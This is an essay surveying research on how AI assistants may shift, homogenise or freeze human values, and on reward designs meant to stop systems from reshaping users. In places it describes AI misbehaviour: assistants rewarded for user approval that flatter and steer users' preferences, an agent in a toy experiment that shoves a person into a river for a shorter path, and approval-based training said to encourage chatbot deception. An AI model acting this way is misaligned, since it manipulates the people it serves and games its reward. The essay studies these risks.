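The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the idea that AIs will fill human jobs to the idea that they will have fairly human values. He adds that if human values really will drift until our descendants' world looks worthless to us, we should worry about human drift too, rather than worry less about AI. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop later generations from changing their values. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, and that this would be true even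 of beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He would rather ask whether the Greeks would approve of our values after thinking it over. Aristotle might, if somebody could convince him that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't easily argue that the Greeks would be persuaded in this way, because he doesn't think reasoning had much to do with the change in values.

### Drift that may already be going badly

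Hanson argues that ordinary drift can be harmful too. *Our Big Oops* compares humanity to a driver who must steer quickly enough for the speed and the bends to stay on the road. Cultures stay on course if there are enough different ones, and enough selection between them, to keep up with changes in the environment and in the cultures themselves. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one went wrong its neighbours soon replaced it. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive, and the world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years for over a century.

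Hanson uses "going wrong" to mean becoming *maladaptive*, or adopting habits that make a people dwindle, whether or not they enjoy those habits. His most plausible example is low fertility. Insular religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling in number every twenty years, and he expects them to dominate the world within a few centuries if this continues. But the trend seems unlikely to last that long, since three centuries would mean fifteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 33,000.

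If Hanson is right, AI is arriving after culture has already lost much of the selection pressure that guided it. He thinks human-level AI could help by bringing back competition between cultures, but only if AIs are free to develop cultures of their own. That might restore selection without preserving any particular thing people value now.

### Speed, reach and feedback

*Machine Culture* describes cultures as evolving through variation, transmission and selection. Earlier technologies have disrupted this process. Gunpowder introduced a new kind of warfare to Europe, for instance, and the printing press changed how ideas spread. But a printing press couldn't write a book or decide which books were worth reading. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually take over every role human thought plays in culture.

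AI systems could produce and refine conspiracy theories or addictive entertainment much faster than people pass such things on. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they might have less time to adapt to what AI produces.

AI also reaches many people through the same few systems. If a thousand families each had a different nanny, the quirks they picked up would largely cancel out across a town, but if they all used the same AI assistant, it would push every family in the same direction. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) compares the danger to German scientific forestry, which began in the eighteenth century. Foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away everything else. Production rose, but the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms. The damage became visible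 only after several generations.

Finally, AI systems learn from text that AI has already influenced. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the resulting text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues note that models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. They say the harm has been small, but they see Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily.

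### When culture no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs, values and art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and ways of settling quarrels do, while others exploit people's weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This limited how harmful a culture could become, though far from perfectly, and nobody had to plan it.

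Today, a joke spreads only if people like it enough to retell it. If household assistants began swapping jokes with one another and keeping the ones that other assistants rated highly, a joke could reach every household in the country without anyone finding it funny. Similarly, an ideology could outlast the people it harmed if AI systems kept spreading it.

In the milder version of this future, human culture thrives but matters less and less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme version, AI systems make culture mainly for each other, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it.

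Hanson's account is a problem for this argument. If cultures hardly ever die any more, AI can't remove a safeguard that peace and wealth removed long ago. But people still choose what to repeat and still have to work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, grants that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and would no longer have to if AI made human labour obsolete.

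Companies also have a reason to suit people's tastes as long as people are paying. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI-made culture may still be aimed at people, but they expect a faster search for engaging material to find more that is both appealing and harmful. The squeak that made the father laugh against his better judgement would be a mild example.

Other critics argue that the danger mostly disappears if each AI does what its user wants, since people could ask where a trend was leading and how to stop it. Defenders of the paper answer that companies and other institutions will deploy most AIs, and that these institutions serve people's interests less well than they seem to. An AI that does what its user wants also wouldn't help a family whose members had stopped wanting to tease each other, because they wouldn't ask for help.

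In response to the suggestion that governments could step in, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that states, culture and the economy would all come to rely less on people at the same time, so none of them could be counted on to correct the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AIs still needed people to tell them, for example, which jokes were funny, culture would still depend on people to pass it on.

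### Values that stop moving

AI could also stop values from changing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole society. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them. Users take this as independent support and become more confident. The chatbot then learns from their greater confidence, so the same evidence is counted again in each cycle.

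In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. People don't talk to each other, but they hear the AI's estimate and it learns theirs. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. The group locks in a false answer if

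(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which a piece of evidence grows or shrinks on a round trip from people to the AI and back. With 200 people and both weights at 0.1, it is 200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2, so old evidence counts twice as much after each trip and soon outweighs anything new. With 50 people, old evidence counts half as much after each trip, so it fades and everyone eventually finds the truth.

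This is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here means anything not exactly right. The measurement errors are independent, so with many users they would mostly cancel out and the locked-in answer could be very close to the truth. The condition also becomes easier to meet as N grows only if the AI doesn't reduce the weight it gives each user as more join. If it averages its users, so that their weights add up to 1, nothing locks in unless people trust the AI more than themselves. But errors that many people share wouldn't cancel out. Values may also have no true answer to measure, and Qiu and colleagues worry that a population could then settle on something harmful, as many societies did when they accepted slavery.

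They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority they took for an expert, but it only summarized the group's own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so real people might well be harder to lead.

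Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT for about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the slope of the trend fell at all three switches they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety showed a downward shift after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

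Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People's questions to a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to their values, since someone may stop asking about religion because the new version is better at writing code.

### Assistants that hold people back

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* shows how personal assistants could slow changes in a society's values without making everyone alike. In this 2026 model, each assistant pulls its user towards an out-of-date record. The conditions people live in keep changing, and so do the values that suit them. At each step, people close 5% of the gap between their own values and the ones that suit current conditions. Without assistants, they end up 20 steps behind, because 5% of 20 steps is one step, which is just enough to keep pace.

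At the model's default settings, the assistant's record trails its user by a further 10 steps. At each step, the assistant pulls the user a tenth of the way back to that record, which undoes one step of progress. The user then has to make up two steps at a time instead of one, which happens only when they are 40 steps behind, twice the lag without the assistant.

If the assistant pulls five times as hard, the lag grows to 120 steps, but the record still trails the user by only 10. Users in the model base their trust in the assistant on how well it matches their present values, so they get no warning that it is holding them back. The paper calls this a *trust trap*. Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding even the small mismatch that remains.

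In one simulation, after conditions changed suddenly and drastically, people with weak assistants soon adapted, while people with strong ones stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. But in the equations for a single user and assistant, values eventually come back into line if conditions stop changing. This kind of lock-in is therefore closer to a long delay than to the permanent error in Qiu's model.

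The delay can spread to institutions, an effect the paper calls double stagnation. Schools and laws partly follow what people already value, so when people change more slowly, institutions do too. If outside pressures alone would move a society's conditions by one unit per step, and institutions follow the public at the same 5% rate at which people adapt, then conditions move half a unit per step without assistants and a third of a unit with them.

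None of these settings comes from measurements of real people, and a step in the model could represent a day or a year. The model also assumes that conditions determine which values are best. The paper says it makes no ethical prescriptions and acknowledges that resisting society is sometimes a moral necessity. If conditions came to reward cruelty, it would be better for people's values to lag behind. The paper proposes that the assistant loosen its hold when its user's values no longer suit current conditions, but this is hard to do for the same reason, because the assistant would have to know which values suit them.

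### What would people have valued without AI?

To measure how much AI has changed people, we need to estimate how they would have changed without it. For example, the conservatives' Reddit comments that Liu and Shu re-examined shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then levelled off. If they still averaged 61 words in 2025, AI would appear to have lengthened them if the earlier decline would otherwise have continued, and to have had no effect if it would have stopped anyway.

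| Without AI, the comments would have | Expected length in 2025 | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped shrinking anyway | 61 words | None |
| Shrunk by the same proportion again | 34 words | 27 words longer |
| Lost the same number of words again | 13 words | 48 words longer |

More data from after 2022 wouldn't settle which row is right, because all of it comes from a world with AI. The ChatGPT conversations have the same problem. Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up a wider variety of moral and political ideas by the end of the year than at the start, but perhaps a narrower variety than they would have if the earlier trend had continued.

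The usual solution is to compare people who use AI with people who don't. This works while AI's effects stay with its users, but the equations behind double stagnation show how it can fail later. Suppose a few people in the society with assistants never use one. They are always about 7 units ahead of their neighbours, but the whole society, including them, falls behind the society without assistants by a sixth of a unit at every step, or 100 units after 600 steps. A study comparing users with non-users would detect only the 7-unit gap.

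A boy whose parents refuse to buy an AI assistant can still be influenced by AI, because he learns what is funny from classmates who have one. To estimate how people's values would have developed without AI, researchers could try training a language model only on text from before ChatGPT and asking it. The model could describe fairly well what people valued in 2022. Its answer for 2040 would be a guess based on extending trends by eighteen years, and nobody could check it against a world without AI.

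## When is a change in values wrong and not ordinary growth?

Even if researchers could measure exactly how much AI had changed a boy's taste in jokes, they would still have to decide whether anything had gone wrong. He would have outgrown some jokes anyway, and his parents would have been glad.

Ammann tries to separate good changes in values from bad ones in her 2023 essay series, *The Value Change Problem*. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can affect how people's values change and will get better at it. She concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

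The second half of that conclusion rules out simply building an assistant that leaves everyone's values unchanged. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks his AI assistant what hobby to take up. If it suggests whatever best fits his current values, he is less likely to come across something he would have learned to care about.

Measurement can narrow people's values in the same way. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their Fitbits. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera. Ammann draws on Nguyen's work to argue that once people put a number on what they value, they pay less attention to what the number leaves out, and so have fewer chances to discover that the number was wrong.

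One reader of the series rejected its first premise, arguing that people have basic values they would never want to lose and that what Ammann calls a change in values is only a change in the means to them. Ammann considers a similar objection, in which someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates loses interest once it is empty, though their values haven't changed. But she points out that one can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, such as tasty food behind chocolate and pleasure behind tasty food. If this is always allowed, nothing could count as a change in values. She also argues that people meet situations they had never imagined, and can't have had values about all of them from the start.

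The third premise now has some direct evidence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a control group with people in conditions meant to make their moral judgements stricter or more lenient. Participants rated how immoral certain behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved at three points. The paper describes the results as lasting changes in core moral values. But new beliefs about the facts could explain some of the change, as with the policy priorities of X's users.

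### Two people who came to love jazz

In Ammann's main example, two people come to love jazz. Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves jazz, and is so bored that he sleeps through part of it. He suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts. It is hard work at first, but eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members feel the same way.

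Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel. Both love jazz, so Ammann concludes that people are judging the process of change. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works rather than whether its decisions are good.

Ammann's criterion is how far the person determined the change themselves, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped on any evening. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods wore down her ability to leave. A reader objected that real cults are very bad at keeping members. That makes Elsa unusual, but Ammann's argument requires only one person who couldn't get out.

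In a third example, Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommendation algorithm begins showing them videos about it. A few weeks later, they are obsessed. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the company that runs the algorithm cares about its profits, but nobody drugged or threatened Finley. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she presents her criterion as a starting point.

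### A change that nobody notices

Ruth, another hypothetical person, is thirty and loves teasing her friends and being teased by them. She starts talking to an AI assistant most evenings. It is pleasant company, takes her side in quarrels and never makes fun of her. Eight years later she no longer enjoys teasing anyone, and she feels insulted when her friends tease her. She is content and hasn't noticed the change, which nobody intended.

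Ruth's assistant may have influenced her partly because she found it agreeable. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants talked to AI assistants with various personalities and opinions. They found assistants that shared their opinions warmer, more trustworthy and more persuasive.

Ammann's criterion doesn't clearly settle Ruth's case. She could have stopped talking to the assistant on any evening, just as Daniel could have stopped going to concerts. But Daniel knew where he was heading, and Ruth didn't know she was changing, so she couldn't redirect the change. If her enjoyment of teasing fell by 2% a month, she wouldn't notice a difference from one month to the next, but after eight years only about 14% of it would be left.

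A change isn't wrong just because it is slow and unnoticed, though, since love often changes people that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Transformative Experience* notes that smiling at someone doesn't transform a person, nor does having coffee or dinner with them. Yet after decades with a partner, people find that their preferences and plans have changed in ways they couldn't have imagined.

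A possible refinement is to ask whether the change would have continued if the person had known about it. Daniel's would have, since he was aiming for it. A happily married person who learned how much their spouse had changed them would probably let the change continue too. Elsa might have left if she had understood the cult's methods early enough. Researchers could test cases like Ruth's by telling half of a group of users, every few months, how much less they were joking with their friends. If those users went back to joking while the others didn't, the change had depended on people not knowing about it.

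### The fox and the vampire

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster writes about people who come to want only what they can have. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference that has adjusted to what is available an *adaptive preference*.

Such preferences are a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Elster points out that they would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though the reason he doesn't want them is that he can't have them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, adds that if preferences could adapt without limit, people would end up satisfied whatever anyone did, so aiming to satisfy preferences would give no guidance.

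Holton also notes that the fable isn't a perfect example, because the fox makes a factual mistake about the grapes. The fox could instead have stopped wanting them while knowing they were sweet. The difference matters for Ruth because, if she has come to believe that her friends mean their jokes unkindly, evidence of their affection might restore her enjoyment. But if she knows they mean well and still dislikes the jokes, there is no mistake to correct.

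A Stoic or a Buddhist may also learn to want only what is available, but deliberately. Elster calls this *character planning* and contrasts it with the fox's change, which happens without the fox's awareness. This is close to Ammann's distinction between Daniel and Elsa. However, Elster warns that it is hubris to think people can master their own souls, and says his earlier work was too enthusiastic about people choosing their characters. If he is right, a demanding standard of self-determination would count most ordinary changes as illegitimate.

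Elster's fox shows why we should be wary of approval after a change. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows that judgements made before a change can be unreliable too. In its opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, the reader has a single chance to become an immortal vampire. The reader's friends have all done it, and they say that life has never had such meaning, but that nobody can understand this without becoming a vampire. Their advice is suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires.

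Paul (2019) explains in her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that a transformative experience changes a person in two connected ways. It teaches them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and it alters what they care about most. Having a first child can do both. Some people find parenthood very different from what they expected but welcome it because becoming parents has changed them.

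Paul advises people to decide by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. In his review of Paul's book, Krister Bykvist (2015) explains that the choice can then be rational only for someone who values the discovery itself, whether the experience turns out good or bad.

This advice wouldn't have helped Ruth, who never faced a single decision. But she had one advantage over Paul's reader, because she already knew what she was losing. Although she couldn't have known at thirty what it was like to be content without teasing, she knew exactly what an evening of it was like. So her opinion at thirty deserves more weight than a human's opinion of life as a vampire.

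### Four tests, one change

These arguments suggest four tests for deciding whether a change was wrong: whether the person would have approved of it beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, whether they would approve if they knew everything relevant, and whether it came about through a fair process. The table applies each test to Daniel, Elsa and Ruth.

| Test | Daniel | Elsa | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
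| Approval beforehand | Passes | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes if she stays in the cult | Passes |
| Approval under full information | Probably passes | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Fair process | Passes | Fails | Unclear |

All four tests agree about Daniel. For Ruth, the two simplest tests give opposite answers and the other two don't settle the matter.

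Whether a person would approve of a change beforehand depends heavily on how the question is put. If someone had asked Ruth at thirty whether she wanted a kind assistant to talk to in the evenings, she would have said yes. If they had asked whether she wanted to lose her taste for teasing within eight years, she would almost certainly have said no. She might also have agreed to each month's tiny change in return for a small benefit, and so ended up with a total change she would have refused. Requiring approval beforehand can also prevent growth. A snobbish eighteen-year-old might be horrified that he will one day enjoy the company of people he now looks down on, but few people would want to prevent that change.

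Ruth now approves of the change, or would if somebody pointed it out to her. Like Alice's satisfaction with her eating habits, her approval is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Disapproval would be much stronger evidence that something did, because she would be objecting in spite of the change.

A study that looks for regret would therefore miss Ruth. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, wrote instructions for recognising when AI had distorted a user's value judgements. These sensibly exclude cases where the AI helps someone put existing values into words, or corrects a factual mistake and the person's values adjust naturally. But they also require the distortion to come from the AI's influence within the conversation being assessed. Ruth spent nearly 3,000 evenings with her assistant, and it might be impossible to find a single conversation that distorted her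 values.

Full information would help her in some ways. She could learn from her messages that the assistant had agreed with her almost every time, and from her friends that they now choose their words carefully around her. But she would also need to know what teasing is like for someone who still enjoys it, and by now she may not remember. She could spend a month with people who tease one another to find out. If she began to enjoy it again, she would be judging by the tastes that month had given her. If she didn't, a longer visit might have changed her mind.

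A reader of Ammann's series suggested that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop it halfway, provided their better-informed self would endorse it. The reader compared this to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle would be dangerous. Ammann thought this was a strong example, but she doubted that each person has just one better-informed self with one opinion, and she didn't see how anyone could find out in practice what that self would accept.

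Whether the process was fair is easier to check, because it depends on facts about what happened. Suppose the developer had told Ruth that long use might make her more sensitive to teasing, and had let her choose a blunter assistant. If she had kept the agreeable one anyway, the change would look more like Daniel's. Suppose instead that training had rewarded the assistant for her approval, and that touchy users approve of agreeable assistants more often. The assistant would have had an influence incentive, and telling Ruth what was happening would have lowered its score. The process would look more like Elsa's, although Ruth would feel the same in both versions.

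The tests could also be combined. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the stricter the requirements should be for their considered approval, disclosure, and ways to contest and undo the influence. It also calls for measures of well-being that don't depend on those preferences. Under this rule, Ruth's assistant would face much stricter requirements than an app that suggests a song, and her satisfaction with it wouldn't be enough to meet them. This seems to me a sensible precaution only if "stricter" doesn't mean that every test must be passed, because then the snobbish eighteen-year-old would never change.

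### Who does the shaping

A rule of this kind leaves developers to decide which changes to permit, and C. S. Lewis distrusted anyone in that position. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) argues that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with nature as its instrument". Suppose one generation could use selective breeding and applied psychology to give its descendants whatever character it liked. Lewis thought the descendants would be weaker, however impressive their machines, because the earlier generation would already have decided how they would use those machines.

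Teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis saw two differences between them and the future "Conditioners" he imagined. First, the Conditioners would have more power. The philosopher John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no interest in poetry, and Lewis was thankful that real mothers and children had been too obstinate to go along with such plans. Second, the old teachers were bound by the morality they taught. The Conditioners would regard morality as something they manufacture, so they couldn't consult it when deciding what kind to make. They could act only on their own impulses, which come from such things as heredity, digestion and the weather.

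Lewis's second difference applies to Ruth's assistant, even though he was worried about people with a plan and nobody planned what happened to her. A mother who teaches her son not to mock people has to live with the results, and he can catch her breaking her own rule. But the assistant doesn't lose friends if Ruth becomes touchy. Lewis thought that only a belief in objective values could keep this kind of power over others from being tyranny. A reader who doesn't share that belief can still accept that people who shape others should live under the same standards.

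His argument also counts against a developer who wants to help. A company that trained its assistants to preserve teasing would be choosing the next generation's sense of humour just as much as one that let teasing disappear.

### Doubts about the whole distinction

Some people think this worry is exaggerated. One reader of Ammann's series pointed out that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group, and rarely object. At first they only pretend to hold the group's values. Pretending is hard to keep up when others are watching, so they soon come to believe what they were pretending to believe. A graduate who joins a law firm may come to care about things that bored her as a student, and nobody calls it corruption. On this view, Ruth's use of her assistant is like joining another social group.

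The same reader still thought some changes were plainly illegitimate, such as a change of personality caused by an iron rod through the skull, but couldn't find a rule that separated these from legitimate changes. A ban on interfering directly with the brain would cover heroin, but also antidepressants. Requiring consent would allow the antidepressants, but a patient might consent without knowing that the drug would, in their case, cause schizophrenia. Even informed consent has problems. Suppose someone is paid a million dollars for each pill they take, and each pill makes them 1% more like a murderer and more willing to take the next one.

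These examples show that the line is hard to draw, but a line may still exist. People also disagree about where hard bargaining becomes blackmail, and courts still convict blackmailers. Colleagues at a law firm would argue with Ruth, get tired of her and perhaps pick up some of her habits, and she would see other groups living differently. An assistant trained to please her would challenge her less. But a close-knit group can be just as flattering, and a developer could build an assistant that disagreed with her, so this difference doesn't hold between all groups and all AI.

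A deeper doubt is whether people can agree on which values are better. Someone who values gentleness could say that Ruth has outgrown a habit of mocking people, while someone who values candour and humility could say that she has become vain and fragile. If they can't agree on whether she has improved, they may not agree on whether anyone wronged her.

*Constructive Alignment* points out that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke because misinformation and addiction helped create it. Feminist scholars have likewise questioned whether society should take a preference for obedience at face value when unequal power produced it. In these cases the earlier preference is suspect, so whether people would have approved of the change beforehand is a poor test of whether it is wrong. The paper concludes that a system that structures people's interactions is never neutral. An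 assistant that never teases anyone therefore already influences what its users are used to.

Ammann's approach lets one condemn what the cult did to Elsa without having an opinion on jazz, but it doesn't fully avoid the dispute, because it relies on self-determination, a value that not everyone ranks first. A monk who vows obedience gives up much of his ability to change course, and may think he is better off without it. Ammann's defence draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that people have so often been wrong about what is right that they should protect their ability to change their minds. This should persuade anyone who thinks they might be mistaken, but not someone who is certain.

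She also admits that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone had some way to back out. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

Even people who accept her criterion would often lack the facts to apply it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI should learn from people whose moral choices shift over time. The AI should follow shifts that reflect genuine moral reasoning, but it might do better to ignore others. To tell them apart, developers need to know what caused the shift, and a record of choices may not show this. For example, a record of Ruth's jokes would show the same decline whether she had decided to be kinder to her friends or had become worse at making jokes.

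## Can a system be built that does not reshape its users?

A developer who can't tell from Ruth's jokes whether she became kinder or lost a skill could try to build an assistant that does not contribute to the change. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, most of which alter what the system is rewarded for.

### A price for changing people

One approach, taken from the problem of the vase, is for the developer to subtract a penalty from the robot's score for every difference between the room it leaves behind and the room as it would have been had the robot done nothing. The developer doesn't have to list vases, sockets and walls, because the penalty covers whatever the robot disturbs.

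Such a penalty can protect the family's teasing only if the assistant's model of the household includes their taste for teasing as a quantity that can change. A penalty based on cameras and door sensors would miss it. The developer also has to decide how many quiet evenings to deduct for each point of change in that taste. Suppose the podcasts bring four extra quiet evenings a month and lower the taste for teasing by two points on a hundred-point scale. If the deduction is one evening per point, the assistant still gains two evenings and keeps playing podcasts. If it is three evenings per point, the assistant stops, but it would also refuse to lend the son a joke book that made him two points keener on teasing, unless the book brought more than six quiet evenings.

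Some penalties depend mainly on what the system can no longer undo. A measure called relative reachability penalizes a system for each situation that it could have brought about if it had done nothing, but now can't. This works for vases, because nobody can unbreak one, but it works less well for people, because the systems with the most power over them would get the smallest penalties. For example, an assistant that was very good at shaping tastes could restore the family's teasing whenever it chose, so the measure would penalize it only slightly for removing the teasing.

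Penalizing the assistant for how much people have changed since the start also rewards it for holding them back. The daughter will outgrow some jokes on her own, and the assistant would score better by preventing that. A better penalty would compare her with a forecast of how she would have developed without the assistant. The recommender trained on all three scores in the 2022 simulation used such a forecast, with some success.

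It isn't always clear what "without the assistant" means, though. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues used a feed ranked by upvotes as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They add that designers who can't say what doing nothing would mean in some setting should be more careful about influence there.

*Constructive Alignment* points out that how a person would develop without intervention is a poor standard if that person is heading into addiction or violence. It suggests that for a teaching system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. That is sensible, but it means the designer chooses whom the user ought to resemble.

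### Removing the reward but not the influence

Farquhar and colleagues design the scoring so that a system gets no reward from changing its users, rather than penalising the change. Their method is for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. People's preferences are their main example.

The method first estimates how the person's preferences would develop after a default action, such as staying silent. For each action the system could take, it then predicts the effects on everything else, but uses the default preferences in place of the ones the action would produce. The system picks the action that scores best under this combined prediction.

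Suppose the family's first assistant could tell the daughter that her father looked hurt. She would then joke less for a few weeks, and fewer doors would slam. But the method calculates the reward as if her taste for jokes had followed its default course. In that calculation the doors slam as often as before, so the remark gets no reward. The podcast still gets full reward because it separates the family that same evening, whatever they think of teasing. The method therefore turns the rough test for telling a rewarded change from a by-product into a training rule, which removes the incentive to cause rewarded changes but does nothing about by-products.

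Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the rule with a small experiment. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent shoves the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and scored every plan as if the person were still in the way. Shoving the person no longer gained the agent anything, so it took the long path.

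Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. If it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it took the short path, which was now clear. They think this is often what designers want, because the agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. This behavior is less reassuring when the delicate thing is a person's beliefs. A system trained this way would have no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he became one anyway, it could serve him conspiracy theories.

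The researchers then tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They used three versions of the default, including a recommender that chose articles at random and the assumption that users' interests stay the same. All three slowed the drift in users' interests, but none stopped it. They did so without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations cause some drift. Accurate ones cause more because they show people the same topics repeatedly.

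The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that an example can show that something is unstable, but that proving stability seems hard. In their example, the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to be the most radicalising. The recommender has no incentive to radicalise the user, but it does so anyway by picking articles for their interest.

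Developers would also have trouble checking the calculation. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity the method optimises, because it describes a household that can't exist, where the daughter's tastes follow one history and everything else follows another. Developers would have to simulate such a household and rely on assumptions about how people change.

They would also have to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. This lets the recommender influence who stays and who leaves.

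### Whose ratings should count?

A system trained on path-specific objectives still needs someone's ratings to score the rest of its plan, and people's ratings change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings to use. The example of Derek, the would-be poet, shows that this choice matters a great deal.

In a five-step version of the example, the assistant either urges Derek to write or leaves him alone at each step. If it urges him, he spends the next step as an unhappy poet; otherwise he spends it not writing, with his old ambition back. In the original example, the unhappy poet rates each step of poetry at −10. This version assumes, for illustration, that the ambitious Derek rates each one at +10 and that both rate any other step at 0.

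| What the assistant does | Total by Derek's ratings at each step | Total by his ratings at the start | Total by his ratings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Urges him at every step | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Urges him four times, then stops | −40 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, the assistant makes Derek a poet for four steps, all of which he hates. When it stops, he gives up poetry, his ambition returns, and he looks back on all four steps with approval. This is the best available plan if the score depends on his final opinion, and Carroll and colleagues also list it as optimal for that objective.

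The next table adds Bob, who starts as a sceptic. Where several plans tie, it follows Carroll and colleagues in giving the least desirable.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Derek | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Left alone | Becomes a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Becomes a poet until the last step | Becomes a believer |
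| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Becomes a poet | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing | Becomes a poet | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but only plans that keep preferences on their natural course are allowed | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Becomes a poet | Left alone |
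| Privileged reward | Those of one self, whom the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Left alone | Left alone |

Natural shifts reward does not work for Derek because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of his preferences would lead the system to make him miserable. Myopic reward does not work for a different reason: urging him changes nothing about the present step, so a system that considers only that step has no reason to hold back.

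A system that maximizes final reward converts Bob even over a single step. Showing him one conspiracy theory turns him into a believer, who rates the result at +100. If the system left him alone, he would remain a sceptic and rate that at +10. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model can do well under such training by winning the reader over, and they suggest that this may help explain flattery and deception in chatbots.

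Real-time reward gives the right result for Derek, but it can also favor influence that a person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they still prefer being left alone, but they rate it at 25 and being influenced at 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 185, because the influenced self rates both options higher.

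Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right self, and most people would consider the sceptical Bob and the unhappy Derek the right ones. But many people would pick the sceptical self for Bob and the energetic self for Diana. Her ratings match his, so no general rule based only on ratings could make both choices.

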